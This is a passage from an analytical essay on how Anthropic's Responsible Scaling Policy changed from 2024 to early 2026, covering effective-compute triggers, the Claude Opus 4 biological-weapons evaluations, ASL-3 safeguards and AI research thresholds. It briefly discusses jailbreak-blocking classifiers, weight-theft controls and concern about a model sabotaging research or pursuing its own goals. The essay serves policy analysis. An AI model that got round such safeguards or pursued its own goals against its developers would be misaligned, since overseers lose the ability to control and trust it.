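The 1x rule works less well when the dangerous model is the one in training. Suppose the run reaches fourfold growth on day 30 and Anthropic decides on day 60 that the day-30 checkpoint needs ASL-3 security. By then the run has reached twice the checkpoint's effective compute and has to stop at once. The rule has no effect until that decision, so it depends on the same tests, and the same month to complete them, as the rest of the policy. Interim measures could then protect the weights Anthropic already has, but they would not allow the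 run to resume, because the rule as written requires the ASL-3 Security Standard itself.

Under version 2.0, Anthropic also "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer crossed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that seriously endangered the world. The rationale was that Anthropic's own addition to the risk would then be small. If it lowered its safeguards, Anthropic would acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate. The 2023 exception had covered only extreme emergencies, but a careless commercial rival could be enough to trigger the new clause. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* accepts the idea but calls for a stronger warning, such as an estimate of how many people Anthropic's risk-taking could be expected to kill each year.

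### Criticism of the looser text

The same author objected that the new schedule promised preliminary checks "routinely" without saying how often. If Anthropic checked a model after five and a half months and again two months later, the comprehensive assessment would start after seven and a half months instead of six. The Anthropic employee who replied in the discussion read the text as already promising an assessment at least every six months. Another commenter thought that was surely the intention, but noted that the new rule governs when testing starts. The 2023 rule had apparently required testers to *finish* within three months of the last round, which is awkward when nobody knows how long the tests will take. If testing took a month, the assessment in the author's example would finish after eight and a half months. The author was less worried that Anthropic would test too rarely than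 that outsiders could no longer tell exactly what it had committed to.

The thread also reproduces a broader complaint from Henry, of the risk-management organisation SaferAI. He thought Anthropic had replaced precise thresholds with qualitative descriptions that amounted to "trust us to handle it appropriately", when he had expected the policy to become more specific as the technology advanced. He also feared that the new leeway would favour scaling over safety as competition grew.

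The post's author agreed that the new text was vaguer and that its threshold for AI research was much higher than the old one. But the old policy had been less precise than SaferAI suggested, because Anthropic had described the tasks behind its 50 percent figure as placeholders. Another participant pointed out that the new security standard was more specific about which attackers Anthropic had to keep out. The post's author came to think that committing to particular safeguards before anyone knew which would work best would waste resources.

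That is a good defence of flexible safeguards but a weaker one of flexible tests, because a fixed test result can stop a company that would rather continue. Anthropic made this argument itself in May, when it wrote that clear advance commitments, even somewhat crude ones, help keep production pressures from relaxing its standards. Under version 2.0, that pressure falls on the two executives who judge whether a written argument is convincing.

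The author therefore wanted strong audits by outsiders. An Anthropic employee replied in the thread that no third party could currently perform one, and called the idea "a fabricated option". Someone from METR disagreed, saying that METR's capacity was a smaller obstacle than whether developers would share access and information. METR could not promise to test every leading developer's models thoroughly at short notice, the person said, but could with much less effort review a test plan, for example, or place an observer inside a company.

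METR's answer is persuasive because an auditor can check the argument for a model's safety without repeating every test. Anthropic promised to commission an outside review roughly once a year, but only of whether it had followed its procedures. It also promised to notify the US government if a model needed more than ASL-2 protection, as Anderson-Samways and colleagues had recommended in March.

The October revision loosened one promise, but the change attracted little notice until the following year. In 2023 Anthropic had promised to define ASL-4 before it trained an ASL-3 model, and in May 2024 it still spoke of setting out the next dangerous capabilities before training. In version 2.0 it promised only to assess a model against the ASL-4 thresholds before deploying it. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, the article *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*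 suggested that the company might have abandoned one of its earliest promises. Anthropic replied that it had made the change in the October revision. The article added a clarification that a marked-up copy of the policy discussed the change, although the company's web page listing the versions did not highlight it.

Outside testing continued under the new policy. A week after it took effect, Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum*, the American and British AI Safety Institutes had jointly tested the model before its release, and METR had assessed it independently.

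## 2024 to 2026: what a fourfold increase in effective compute measures

Anthropic kept the fourfold trigger in October 2024, so it still needed a way to tell when effective compute had grown that much. A developer can count the FLOP it uses in a training run, but it has to estimate effective compute, and the estimate depends on what it compares.

### Three measurements of one model

In version 1.0, Anthropic suggested comparing models by their loss on a test set. In version 2.0, Anthropic planned to compare pretrained models on a weighted collection of datasets relevant to its capability thresholds, such as coding and science. It called this an open research question and said it might replace the metric. Researchers who study the pace of AI progress often instead multiply the growth in FLOP by an estimate of how much more efficient training methods have become.

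These methods can give different results for the same model. Suppose a developer trains model A with 10²⁵ FLOP and, five months later, model B with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. B's loss is 5 percent lower than A's, and B scores 18 points higher on a coding test and 6 points higher on a science test. With A's training methods, each doubling of compute would have added 5 points to either score.

| Method | Calculation | Growth in effective compute | Fourfold trigger reached? |
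|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, on the 2020 scaling-law fit | 5 percent lower loss | 2.8 times | No |
| Tests, with equal weights | 12 points, or 2.4 doublings | 5.3 times | Yes |
| Tests, with three-quarters of the weight on science | 9 points, or 1.8 doublings | 3.5 times | No |
| FLOP times an efficiency gain of 3 times a year | 2 × 1.6 | 3.2 times | No |
| FLOP times an efficiency gain of 6 times a year | 2 × 2.1 | 4.2 times | Yes |

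Every measurement in the table could be accurate. B improved more at coding than at predicting text in general, so its growth looks larger when coding counts for more. If the developer is mainly worried about a model's coding ability, the tests are a better guide than the loss. But Version 2.0 does not specify any weights, so someone has to choose them, and in this example moving weight from coding to science removes the obligation to run a full assessment.

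The multiplication doesn't depend on how B turns out, so a developer can do it before training starts. But it gives the same figure whether the run fails or succeeds.

### The Claude models on a common scale

A large public version of the test-based method appeared in December 2025. Working at Google DeepMind and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability, *C*, and the benchmark's difficulty, *D*:

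$$\text{score} = \sigma(\alpha (C - D))$$

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100 percent, and α sets how steep it is for that benchmark. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. Because many models had been tested on several of the same benchmarks, the researchers could estimate all the capabilities and difficulties together and compare models that had no benchmarks in common.

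They then related capability to training compute, *F*:

$$C = k \ln F + b$$

The slope *k* is the gain in capability for each unit increase in the natural log of compute, and *b* reflects the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimate of *k* comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, chosen because the models within each family share a training recipe but differ in compute. The average slope was 0.168. With the same algorithms and data, quadrupling compute therefore adds 0.168 × ln 4, or about 0.23 units of capability.

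A rough check using the published scores supports Anthropic's judgment that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached the fourfold trigger. Claude 3 Opus has a capability score of 1.67, and the June 2024 Sonnet has 1.81. That difference corresponds to about 2.3 times the compute using the average slope, and to between 2 and 3.2 times using the slopes of the individual Llama families.

The upgraded Sonnet of October 2024 scores 1.97, which corresponds to 6 times the compute of Opus using the average slope and at least 4.5 times using any of the three slopes. On this scale, the upgrade passed the fourfold threshold, which the earlier model of the same name had not. The comparison is loose because the slope comes from another company's models and the benchmarks don't test dangerous capabilities. The scores are also for finished models, whereas Anthropic planned to apply its compute trigger to pretrained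 models and handle later improvements separately.

### Converting post-training into compute

Anthropic could have tried to express those later improvements in compute too. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, December 2023) proposed a measure called the compute-equivalent gain. A researcher measures a model's performance with and without a technique, then estimates how much training compute a model without the technique would need to reach the higher score. Dividing that estimate by the compute actually used gives the gain.

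One example is a verifier, a copy of the model fine-tuned to judge whether a solution is correct. The original model writes 100 solutions to a mathematical word problem and the verifier picks one. With a verifier, a model with 6 billion parameters outperformed a fine-tuned model with 175 billion, which had taken about 26 times as much compute to train. The compute-equivalent gain is therefore more than 26. Fine-tuning the verifier used about 0.05 percent of the original training compute, but each answer then took about 200 times as much compute to produce.

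Most of the surveyed techniques had a gain above 5 on at least one benchmark, and some were above 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent of the original training. Chain-of-thought prompting needed no fine-tuning and had a gain of more than 9 on many benchmarks. It was among the techniques missing from some of Anthropic's tests in 2024. In the original scheme, an omission worth a factor of 9 would have exceeded the sixfold buffer.

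That comparison probably exaggerates the harm from the omission. The chain-of-thought estimate relies on a large model trained on too little data for its size, which makes the technique look more valuable than it is. Davidson and colleagues got much lower figures from another set of models. They ran no experiments and relied on results published by researchers who had an incentive to choose benchmarks that made their techniques look good.

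The gain also varies widely between tasks. Training a model to follow instructions, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT, raised human ratings of how well it followed them as much as a more than 3,900-fold increase in training compute would have, but it brought no gain on many standard language benchmarks. A very high figure may only mean that extra compute hardly helps on that test. The measure has no meaning for some techniques, such as giving a model tools to browse the web or run programs, because a language model without those tools can't do either, however much compute went into training it. Nobody can simply multiply the gains from several techniques, since the benefits probably diminish as a developer adds more.

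Anthropic said it had no metric precise enough for these improvements, so version 2.0 called for an assessment after six months of them instead. This was a reasonable choice given the spread in the estimates, because a six-month deadline is unambiguous and covers prompting, tools and fine-tuning alike. But it works well only if progress is fairly steady. If a technique with a large gain appeared a week after an assessment, the next assessment could be almost six months away, unless the Responsible Scaling Officer ordered it sooner.

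### How many days a fourfold increase takes

If raw training compute grows by a factor *r* each year and methods become *e* times as efficient, the number of days until effective compute has grown fourfold is

$$365 \times \frac{\ln 4}{\ln(r \times e)}$$

In a footnote to its AI research threshold, Anthropic estimated that from 2018 to 2024, compute for frontier models grew by a factor of 4.2 a year, algorithmic efficiency by 2.8 and the benefit of post-training by 3, for a combined factor of about 35. Without post-training, the combined factor is just under 12 a year, and a fourfold increase takes about 205 days. At the historical pace, the six-month deadline would therefore come about three weeks before the compute trigger. In those six months, total effective compute, including post-training, would grow nearly sixfold.

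The estimate of 2.8 came from research on language models up to 2023. A widely cited 2024 paper by Ho and other researchers put the gain at about 3 times a year. With their new scale, Ho and colleagues found about 6. Among leading models, the part of capability that compute did not explain rose by 0.297 units a year, and dividing this by the slope of 0.168 gives

$$e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6$$

The uncertainty comes largely from the slope, which measures how quickly capability rises with compute. If the slope is low, better methods must account for more of the observed progress. The Llama 2 models have a slope of 0.20, which implies a gain of 4 times a year, while the Llama 3.1 models have a slope of 0.12, which implies 20 times a year. The researchers distrusted the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to leave it out. Their full range ran from 1, meaning no improvement, to 50.

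*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a post from the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave a much higher estimate the same month. For each of several levels on a benchmark index, the author measured how quickly the minimum compute used to reach that level fell between 2023 and 2025. The median was a 16-fold drop per year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold.

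The rates for individual levels ranged from 2 to 30,000 times a year, so neither summary figure is reliable. In the comments, Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher who co-wrote the *Rosetta Stone* paper, objected that the result depended on two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. When the author recalculated without them, the average fell from 57 to 44 but the median stayed at 16, and Shah accepted that his claim had been wrong. He still thought the method overestimated progress, partly because newer models are more likely to have been tuned to do well on benchmarks, but he agreed that 3 times a year was too low. The author forecast a rate of about 20 times for the following year, with an 80 percent chance that it would be between 2 and 200.

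The author emphasised that these are rates of catching up, which describe how quickly someone can repeat an achievement with less compute. A follower can train a small model on the outputs of a better one, but a company at the frontier has no better model to copy. The catch-up rate is therefore relevant to how soon others could build a dangerous model, but it probably overstates how fast effective compute grows at the leading developer.

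A later essay, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, gives a best guess of 10 times a year after accounting for all training compute, including post-training. Its 80 percent range is 2 to 50, and the author added that his answer might change from day to day.

The growth rate of raw compute is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts it at 5 times a year for the models that used the most compute. But most of the best-performing models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, which is at most about 1.6 times a year. The table shows how long a fourfold increase takes at each rate.

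| Efficiency gain per year | Source | Days, if raw compute grows 5 times a year | Days, if raw compute grows 3 times in 2.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Earlier paper by Ho and others (2024) | 187 | 329 |
| 6 times | Ho and colleagues | 149 | 227 |
| 10 times | Epoch AI | 129 | 185 |
| 16 times | MIRI, median | 115 | 158 |
| 60 times | MIRI, weighted average | 89 | 112 |

A developer relying on this trigger alone would run a full assessment about every eleven months if it believed the lowest estimate and the slower compute growth, or every three months if it believed the highest estimate and the faster growth. In either case, it could truthfully say that it tested at every fourfold increase in effective compute.

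Multiplying FLOP by a fixed factor assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, but the saving may vary with scale. Epoch AI describes experiments that compared a modern transformer, the type of network behind current language models, with an older design called an LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extending the curves to 10²³ FLOP gives a gain of more than 20,000 times, but that scale is at least five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments.

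If gains grow with scale in this way, a developer that tests a new method only in small experiments will underestimate the effective compute of its next large run. Some of the progress may also come from better data rather than better algorithms, as the essay argues. A single improved dataset could sharply raise one ability and barely change the others, so a general efficiency figure would be a poor guide to the abilities that matter for safety.

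### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

The fourfold rule dates from a time when most of a model's training compute went into pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. According to Epoch AI, developers until recently used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training in most language models. Around September 2024, they found ways to use much more post-training compute productively in reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Much of this additional training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program adjusts its parameters to make successful attempts more likely.

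Epoch AI estimated that these techniques let a developer cut pretraining roughly tenfold and get the same performance. In its illustration, a company that had spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could now spend $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on post-training, which cuts the total by a factor of about nine.

A developer that tracked effective compute through pretraining loss would badly underestimate a model that could do everything its predecessor could with a tenth of the pretraining compute. On the 2020 scaling-law fit, that tenfold cut raises the loss by about 12 percent, so the new model would look like a large step backwards.

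GPT-5 shows how poorly training FLOP can track ability. Each earlier generation of GPT used around 100 times the compute of the one before, and continuing the pattern would have required about 10²⁷ FLOP for pretraining, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. But Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, released earlier the same year. OpenAI was under pressure from competitors, and post-training a smaller model brought larger gains for the money. Applying the new post-training methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more experiments and data than OpenAI had time to prepare.

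GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 on the scale that Ho and colleagues built, and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, scores 2.65. That gain corresponds to about 28 times the compute using their average slope, and to between 16 and 106 times using the slopes of the individual Llama families. All of these are far above fourfold, but a rule based on raw FLOP would not have required a new assessment of GPT-5.

Compute and ability can diverge quickly. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. Suppose a model starts with 100 units of pretraining compute and 1 unit of post-training compute, and only the post-training grows in later versions. After four months, total compute has risen by 9 percent. It reaches four times its original level only after post-training has grown about 300-fold, which takes almost ten months.

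Epoch AI also thought that tripling post-training compute was at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. If that holds for a fourfold increase too, then in under two and a half months the model gains as much ability as it would from quadrupling pretraining compute, while its total compute rises by only 3 percent.

Version 2.0's compute trigger concerned pretraining, so this growth would fall under the six-month deadline instead. At that rate, post-training compute would grow more than 30-fold in six months. Anthropic had informally estimated past post-training progress at 3 times a year, which implied an improvement worth only about 1.7 times the compute in six months. The faster rate could not continue for long, because post-training would soon take up most of the training budget. Epoch AI expected it to last little more than a year and expected GPT-6 to need more compute than GPT-4.5.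 Still, a year is long enough for two six-month gaps between assessments.

Reasoning also lets people get more ability from a model after training has ended. With the same weights, a model can produce a longer chain of reasoning or try a problem many times, which takes more inference compute (the compute used to answer). Davidson and colleagues give an early example from AlphaCode, a system that writes programs. Its 300-million-parameter model, with a million attempts at each problem, beat a 9-billion-parameter model with a thousand attempts. Training the larger model had taken about 100 times as much compute. A more recent example is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 50 on the benchmark index with reasoning switched on and 41 with it off, according to a commenter on the MIRI post.

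Claude 3.7 Sonnet's training compute is the same however much inference compute people use to run it. Testers therefore have to decide how much inference compute to allow before they can say what a model can do. If they allow $10 per task and a thief with the stolen weights is willing to spend $1,000, the tests may understate the danger even though nobody has trained the model further.

### Whether compute is still a useful trigger

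Compute has a major practical advantage over test scores because a developer knows the planned FLOP before a run begins. It can book testers for a particular week and hold the training team to the date, whereas a test score is available only once there is a model or checkpoint to test. Outsiders can also check FLOP fairly easily from the number of chips and the hours they ran, and Davidson and colleagues noted that a system for monitoring access to large numbers of chips could identify frontier training runs.

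But most of this advantage belongs to raw FLOP. Effective compute includes a yearly efficiency gain that could plausibly be 3-fold or 16-fold, and a manager who wants to postpone an assessment can defend the lower number. Even raw FLOP can be disputed. Epoch AI asked whether a small model's total should include the compute that went into a large model that wrote its training data. The answer can matter a great deal. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a small model that learned from a larger one called BERT and kept 97 percent of its capabilities with about 3 percent of the training compute.

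Davidson and colleagues argued in 2023 that rules covering only large training runs miss cheap improvements made afterwards, often by people who could never have afforded the original run. They recommended extending such rules to post-training and deployment. They thought a developer might need a smaller safety buffer if it monitored how customers used its model and blocked risky enhancements, but these measures would not help once someone had stolen the weights.

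General benchmarks would measure the gains from reinforcement learning that a FLOP count leaves out. When Ho and colleagues tested their scale on simulated data with moderate noise, it detected a sudden doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months. It also raised a false alarm in 38 percent of simulations without any acceleration. Benchmarks become too easy within a few years or even months, and a developer can train a model to do well on them. An average score can also hide the ability that matters most. Several Claude models did better at coding than their overall capability predicted and worse on a test involving images.

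A fixed schedule is the simplest trigger for a risk assessment and covers every kind of improvement, but, as the 120-day run showed, it doesn't adjust to how fast the developer is progressing.

The most direct approach is to run automated tests of dangerous abilities and start a full assessment when scores rise by a set amount. Version 2.0 comes close to this, because Anthropic defined its compute trigger by performance on tests in areas relevant to risk. But Anthropic then converted the result into compute, which requires an uncertain estimate of how quickly scores rise with scale. The conversion made sense in 2023, when Anthropic wanted to compare growth between tests with a buffer that was also measured in compute. By October 2024 it no longer required a buffer of any particular size, so it had much less reason to convert.

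Compute would work better for scheduling those automated tests than for measuring ability. A developer could run them at planned FLOP counts during pretraining, and again at every fourfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute, which it also knows in advance. At the growth rate Epoch AI cites, the second rule would mean testing about every ten weeks. A calendar deadline would cover new prompts and tools. This schedule would produce more preliminary tests and more false alarms, but automated tests are easy to repeat, and the developer would no longer have to determine whether methods had improved threefold or sixtyfold before deciding whether to run them.

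## 2025 to February 2026: models near thresholds before tests and safeguards are settled

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, although it had not decided whether the model needed them. Tests showed that Opus 4 was near the threshold for CBRN weapons, but not whether it had crossed it. Over the next nine months, Anthropic also found it harder to judge whether its models had reached the threshold for AI research. Even an assessment that started on time could now fail to give a clear answer.

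### The biological-weapons tests on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 distinguishes rule-out tests from rule-in tests. If a model does badly on a rule-out test, testers can conclude that it is below a threshold. A rule-in test has to show that a model has crossed a threshold, so it sets a higher bar and typically requires a trial with human participants. Most of Anthropic's tests were rule-out tests. Staff ran them on several versions saved during training, some with the safety training removed, and reported every version's scores to the decision-makers.

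In the most informative test, a controlled trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group could use only basic internet resources, while other groups also had a Claude model without safeguards. Specialists at Deloitte, a consultancy, graded the plans.

The control group scored 25 percent on average, the Sonnet 4 group 42 percent and the Opus 4 group 63 percent. Sonnet 4 multiplied the score by 1.70 and Opus 4 by 2.53. Anthropic had judged that a factor of up to 2.8 kept the risk acceptable and that a factor of 5 would add significant risk.

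Opus 4's result was on the acceptable side of the threshold, but Anthropic rightly thought it too close, in such a small trial, to rule out the need for ASL-3. If the control group had averaged 22.5 percent instead of 25, the same plans from the Opus 4 group would have given a factor of exactly 2.8. Anthropic put the uncertainty on each group's average at plus or minus 13 percentage points.

No model could have reached the upper bar of 5, because the control score was 25 percent and even perfect plans would have given a factor of only 4. The trial could support ruling the danger out, but by that measure it could not have shown that the danger was present. Every participant made critical errors. The trial was also a weak proxy for a real attack, which requires materials, persistence and practical laboratory skill.

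The other tests gave mixed results.

| Test | Level that would count as a warning | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | Above 80 percent; below 50 percent rules the danger out | 83 percent on one, 72 percent on the other, with five attempts |
| Virology questions with images | The expert average of 22.1 percent | Above it, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet already was |
| 33 questions about biological weapons | Matching or beating experts on 27 | Better than experts on 17 |
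| Designing virus DNA that evades the screening of orders | A workable design that evades several screening methods, for at least one pathogen | No design that was both workable and evasive |
| Four sets of laboratory-biology questions | Human level on all four | Human level or better on three |

Deloitte's biosecurity staff also questioned the models for three days. They found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk at some steps in acquiring a weapon, but still made errors that would have stopped many attackers. Several outside testers told Anthropic that Opus 4 behaved qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before.

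Some of these tests no longer provided much information. Opus 4 and its predecessor both passed the bar on the image questions, so that test could not distinguish them, and Anthropic called it saturated. Opus 4 did slightly worse than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the weapons questions, but Anthropic considered the human grading unreliable. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that models across the field had gone from below expert level in early 2023 to near-perfect scores on most published multiple-choice tests of biological risk. Epoch AI did not count the image questions as saturated, apparently because models still had room to improve on them. But once models pass a test's bar, the test can no longer help rule out danger, even if their scores are far from perfect.

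Anthropic left Sonnet 4 at ASL-2. The model scored 55 and 63.5 percent on the long virology tasks, in the middle range where Anthropic's rules called for more evaluation. Anthropic based the decision on the other evidence, including the controlled trial and the views of outside experts, who found Sonnet 4 similar to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and clearly weaker than Opus 4. The trial had used an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable, and Anthropic planned further tests.

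The uncertainty about Opus 4 was a reason not to release it under ASL-2, because since October 2024 the policy had called for stronger safeguards in cases of doubt.

Anthropic also had to show that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4 safeguards. A biosecurity expert spent two days trying to get help designing new weapons and found Opus 4 about as capable as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On four of six computational biology tasks, all the models scored clearly below the threshold. A set of creative biology questions had no agreed threshold, so Anthropic treated a score close to the previous model's as weak evidence of safety. It recognised that a series of small gains could hide the fact that a model had crossed a threshold. The comparison with Claude 2.1 in 2024 had the same weakness.

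### Safeguards applied as a precaution

Anthropic did not pause, because it had the safeguards ready. After releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it had noticed some improvement on weapons-related tasks and expected a model to approach the threshold soon, so it decided to protect its next most advanced model to the ASL-3 standard whether or not the tests required it. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company wanted to be prepared before the protections became necessary and to start learning how to improve them.

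Supporters of conditional scaling had hoped a developer would behave this way. Anthropic's documents do not show how much the pause rule contributed, since a company that expected a dangerous model might have prepared for it even without the rule.

Anthropic's announcement, *Activating ASL3 Protections*, says that the policy allows the company to apply a higher standard than it is sure a model needs. Anthropic did not know whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but its policy required the safeguards once it could not show that the model was far enough below. The choice was therefore less voluntary than the word "precautionary" can make it sound. Anthropic could remove the safeguards if later tests showed that the model did not need them.

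The main safeguard against misuse was a set of classifiers, language models that read users' prompts and Claude's answers as they appear and block harmful ones. Anthropic wrote a list of prohibited, borderline and permitted uses, generated artificial examples of each, and trained the classifiers on them. It mainly aimed to stop universal jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting that reliably get past a model's protections, because an attacker who needs help with a long process has to get past those protections repeatedly.

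Anthropic also monitored conversations after they took place, paid outsiders who reported jailbreaks, and planned to strengthen the classifiers within days or weeks of discovering a new jailbreak. Its testers had already found a few potentially effective jailbreaks, and Anthropic said it had remedies for them.

The new safeguards blocked every harmful answer when staff repeated a set of simple harmful prompts about biology. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because Anthropic was concerned about extended help over many exchanges. The threshold also includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, but at first the classifiers dealt only with biological ones. Anthropic relied on government bodies to test for the other three and did not run its own tests.

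Anthropic introduced more than 100 security controls to protect the weights. Anyone who needed access had to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. Anthropic also began to limit how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. If a model's weights took up a terabyte and data could leave at one megabyte per second, copying them would take more than 11 days, giving the security team time to notice. Anthropic called these limits preliminary and was still working to reduce the exceptions to its controls. About 5.2 percent of its employees worked in security and related areas, near the low end of the 5 to 10 percent it had expected the standard to require.

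Anthropic announced the new security standard when it released Opus 4. The announcement does not show how well the company had protected the model's weights during training and testing, when a thief could already have taken them.

### Version 2.2 and the employees outside its scope

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 14 May 2025, the same month as the activation. It changed a footnote about which insiders the ASL-3 security standard had to stop. Under version 2.1, the standard covered most insider risk and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders, whether or not they worked for a state.

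Anthropic defined sophisticated insiders by their access rather than their skill, as anyone who has persistent access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. The standard still covered employees without such access, but it no longer had to stop those with it, who were best placed to steal a model.

Anthropic narrowed the standard just before declaring that its safeguards met it, so outsiders cannot tell whether they would have met the earlier version. Anthropic described the amendment as a minor revision. It had promised only to publish changes before they took effect, and it did that.

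In the policy's changelog, Anthropic defended the substance of the change. It argued that the CBRN threat it was guarding against required many people to have access to an unprotected model, which was more likely to come from a universal jailbreak than from theft. Few employees could steal a model, so they did not change the risk much. For a model that could automate AI research, Anthropic was mainly concerned about sabotage by the model itself, and excluding some human thieves made little difference to that risk.

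This is only a partial answer to the objection. A jailbreak may well be more likely than a theft, but Anthropic can patch a jailbreak and cannot recall stolen weights. One employee who published the weights could also give a large number of people an unprotected model, the situation described in the changelog. In practice, these employees still needed a second person's approval, so Anthropic's protections were somewhat better than the amended standard required. Anthropic does not explain in the changelog why the amendment had to come before the activation.

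### What became of the promise to define ASL-4

In 2023 Anthropic had promised to define ASL-4 before it first trained an ASL-3 model, and version 2.0 moved the deadline to before release. At that point Anthropic was still working on the thresholds.

Version 2.1, which took effect on 31 March 2025, added some of the missing thresholds. A model would reach the next CBRN threshold if it substantially helped a moderately resourced state programme, for instance by letting a team with the skills of new biology PhDs approximate a world-class, state-backed weapons team. But Anthropic left the ASL-4 safeguards to a future update, and they were still missing from version 2.2.

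Anthropic said in the changelog for version 2.1 that it was dropping its promise to define tests for each level by the time it developed models at the level below. It argued that dangerous capabilities do not come in neat levels, so the promise added needless complexity. Instead, it would reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. It also promised to describe the safeguards for each threshold before training or deploying a model that reached that threshold.

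The argument about levels is sound, because a model can be dangerous in biology and harmless in AI research, and a single number doesn't show the difference. But Anthropic could have dropped the levels and kept the advance notice, for example by promising to describe the next set of safeguards for biology before training a model that needed the current set. Under the replacement, the safeguards need to exist only just before the model does, and someone has to predict correctly which training run will cross the threshold.

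Whether Anthropic broke its promise depends on which version of its policy is applied. By the time it released Opus 4, the policy no longer contained the promise, and the board had the power to change the policy. If the 2023 text had applied and Opus 4 counted as an ASL-3 model, Anthropic would not have met it, because it had not yet specified the ASL-4 safeguards. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* suggests that the company might have abandoned an early commitment, and it did so by amending the policy.

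The unwritten safeguards also left a gap in the pause rule. The detailed restrictions in version 2.2, including the pause in training, apply only when a model needs ASL-3 safeguards that are not ready. For a model that needed ASL-4 safeguards, only the policy's general commitment not to train or deploy catastrophically dangerous models without adequate protection would have applied.

### An AI research threshold measured in effective compute

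Version 2.0 had put two abilities under one AI research threshold, and Anthropic expected it to require more than ASL-3 security. Version 2.1 gave each ability its own threshold. AI R&D-4 covered models that could fully automate the job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works only remotely. It required ASL-3 security and a written argument that Anthropic had reduced the risks from a model pursuing its own goals to an acceptable level. AI R&D-5 was the ability to dramatically speed up effective scaling, and it required at least ASL-4 security.

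Anthropic defined the speed-up numerically, starting from its estimate that effective compute, including post-training, had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024 (4.2 × 2.8 × 3). The threshold is two years of such progress in one year. That is 35², or 1,225, which Anthropic rounded to about 1,000. At that pace, the time needed for a fourfold increase is

$$365 \times \frac{\ln 4}{\ln 1000} \approx 73 \text{ days}$$

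compared with about 142 days at the historical pace. Without post-training, the doubled pace gives a fourfold increase about every 103 days.

The policy allowed about a month after the trigger for testing and a decision. If growth is steady and includes post-training, effective compute that is four times the last assessed model's at the trigger would reach 5.4 times that level 30 days later at the historical pace, and 7.1 times at the doubled pace. The old sixfold buffer would have been large enough only at the historical pace. At the doubled pace, effective compute would grow more than 30-fold between two assessments six months apart. A model that crossed this threshold would therefore also make Anthropic's timetable for catching dangerous models too slow.

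It would be hard to tell when that had happened. The definition concerns the world's most capable model, which may belong to a competitor that does not publish its training compute. Estimates of yearly efficiency gains now range from 3-fold to 60-fold. Someone who compared a newer, higher estimate with the 2.8-fold gain in Anthropic's baseline could report a large acceleration when only the method of estimating had changed. Companies buying far more chips could also help push growth to 1,000-fold, without any model causing it.

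Anthropic therefore relied on an easier check. If a model could not do a wide range of programming tasks that take a human expert two to eight hours, it could not have crossed either research threshold. Opus 4 came close enough to weaken this check. It solved an average of 16.6 out of 42 hard programming problems from real software projects, below the bar of 21. On a data-cleaning task from METR, it succeeded in 33 percent of attempts, above the bar of 20 percent, and Anthropic no longer considered that task valid for ruling out the ability.

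Testers also gave Opus 4 tasks taken more directly from AI research. In its best attempt, it made one piece of low-level code run about 73 times as fast, but it did not reach the threshold on the hardest version. It sped up the training of a small language model threefold on average, while an expert had achieved a fourfold speedup. On a newer set of research tasks, it did worse than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic also surveyed its own researchers, who reported some productivity gains but all agreed that Opus 4 could not do the work of an entry-level colleague.

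### Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and the sabotage reports

A unanimous survey supported by test results mostly well below the threshold is fairly convincing. Later models were harder to judge, and Anthropic said in the system cards for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and Opus 4.6 that it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out AI R&D-4 with confidence. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic repeated this and determined that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but acknowledged that the judgment required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like".

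The wording of the threshold added to the difficulty. Version 2.0 said Anthropic would assess a model's ability to replace a researcher by its performance on representative tasks, but version 2.2 omits that phrase. The question is then whether a model can do a whole job, including the parts that nobody has turned into a test. As models pass the available tests, more of the answer depends on the impressions of people who work with the models.

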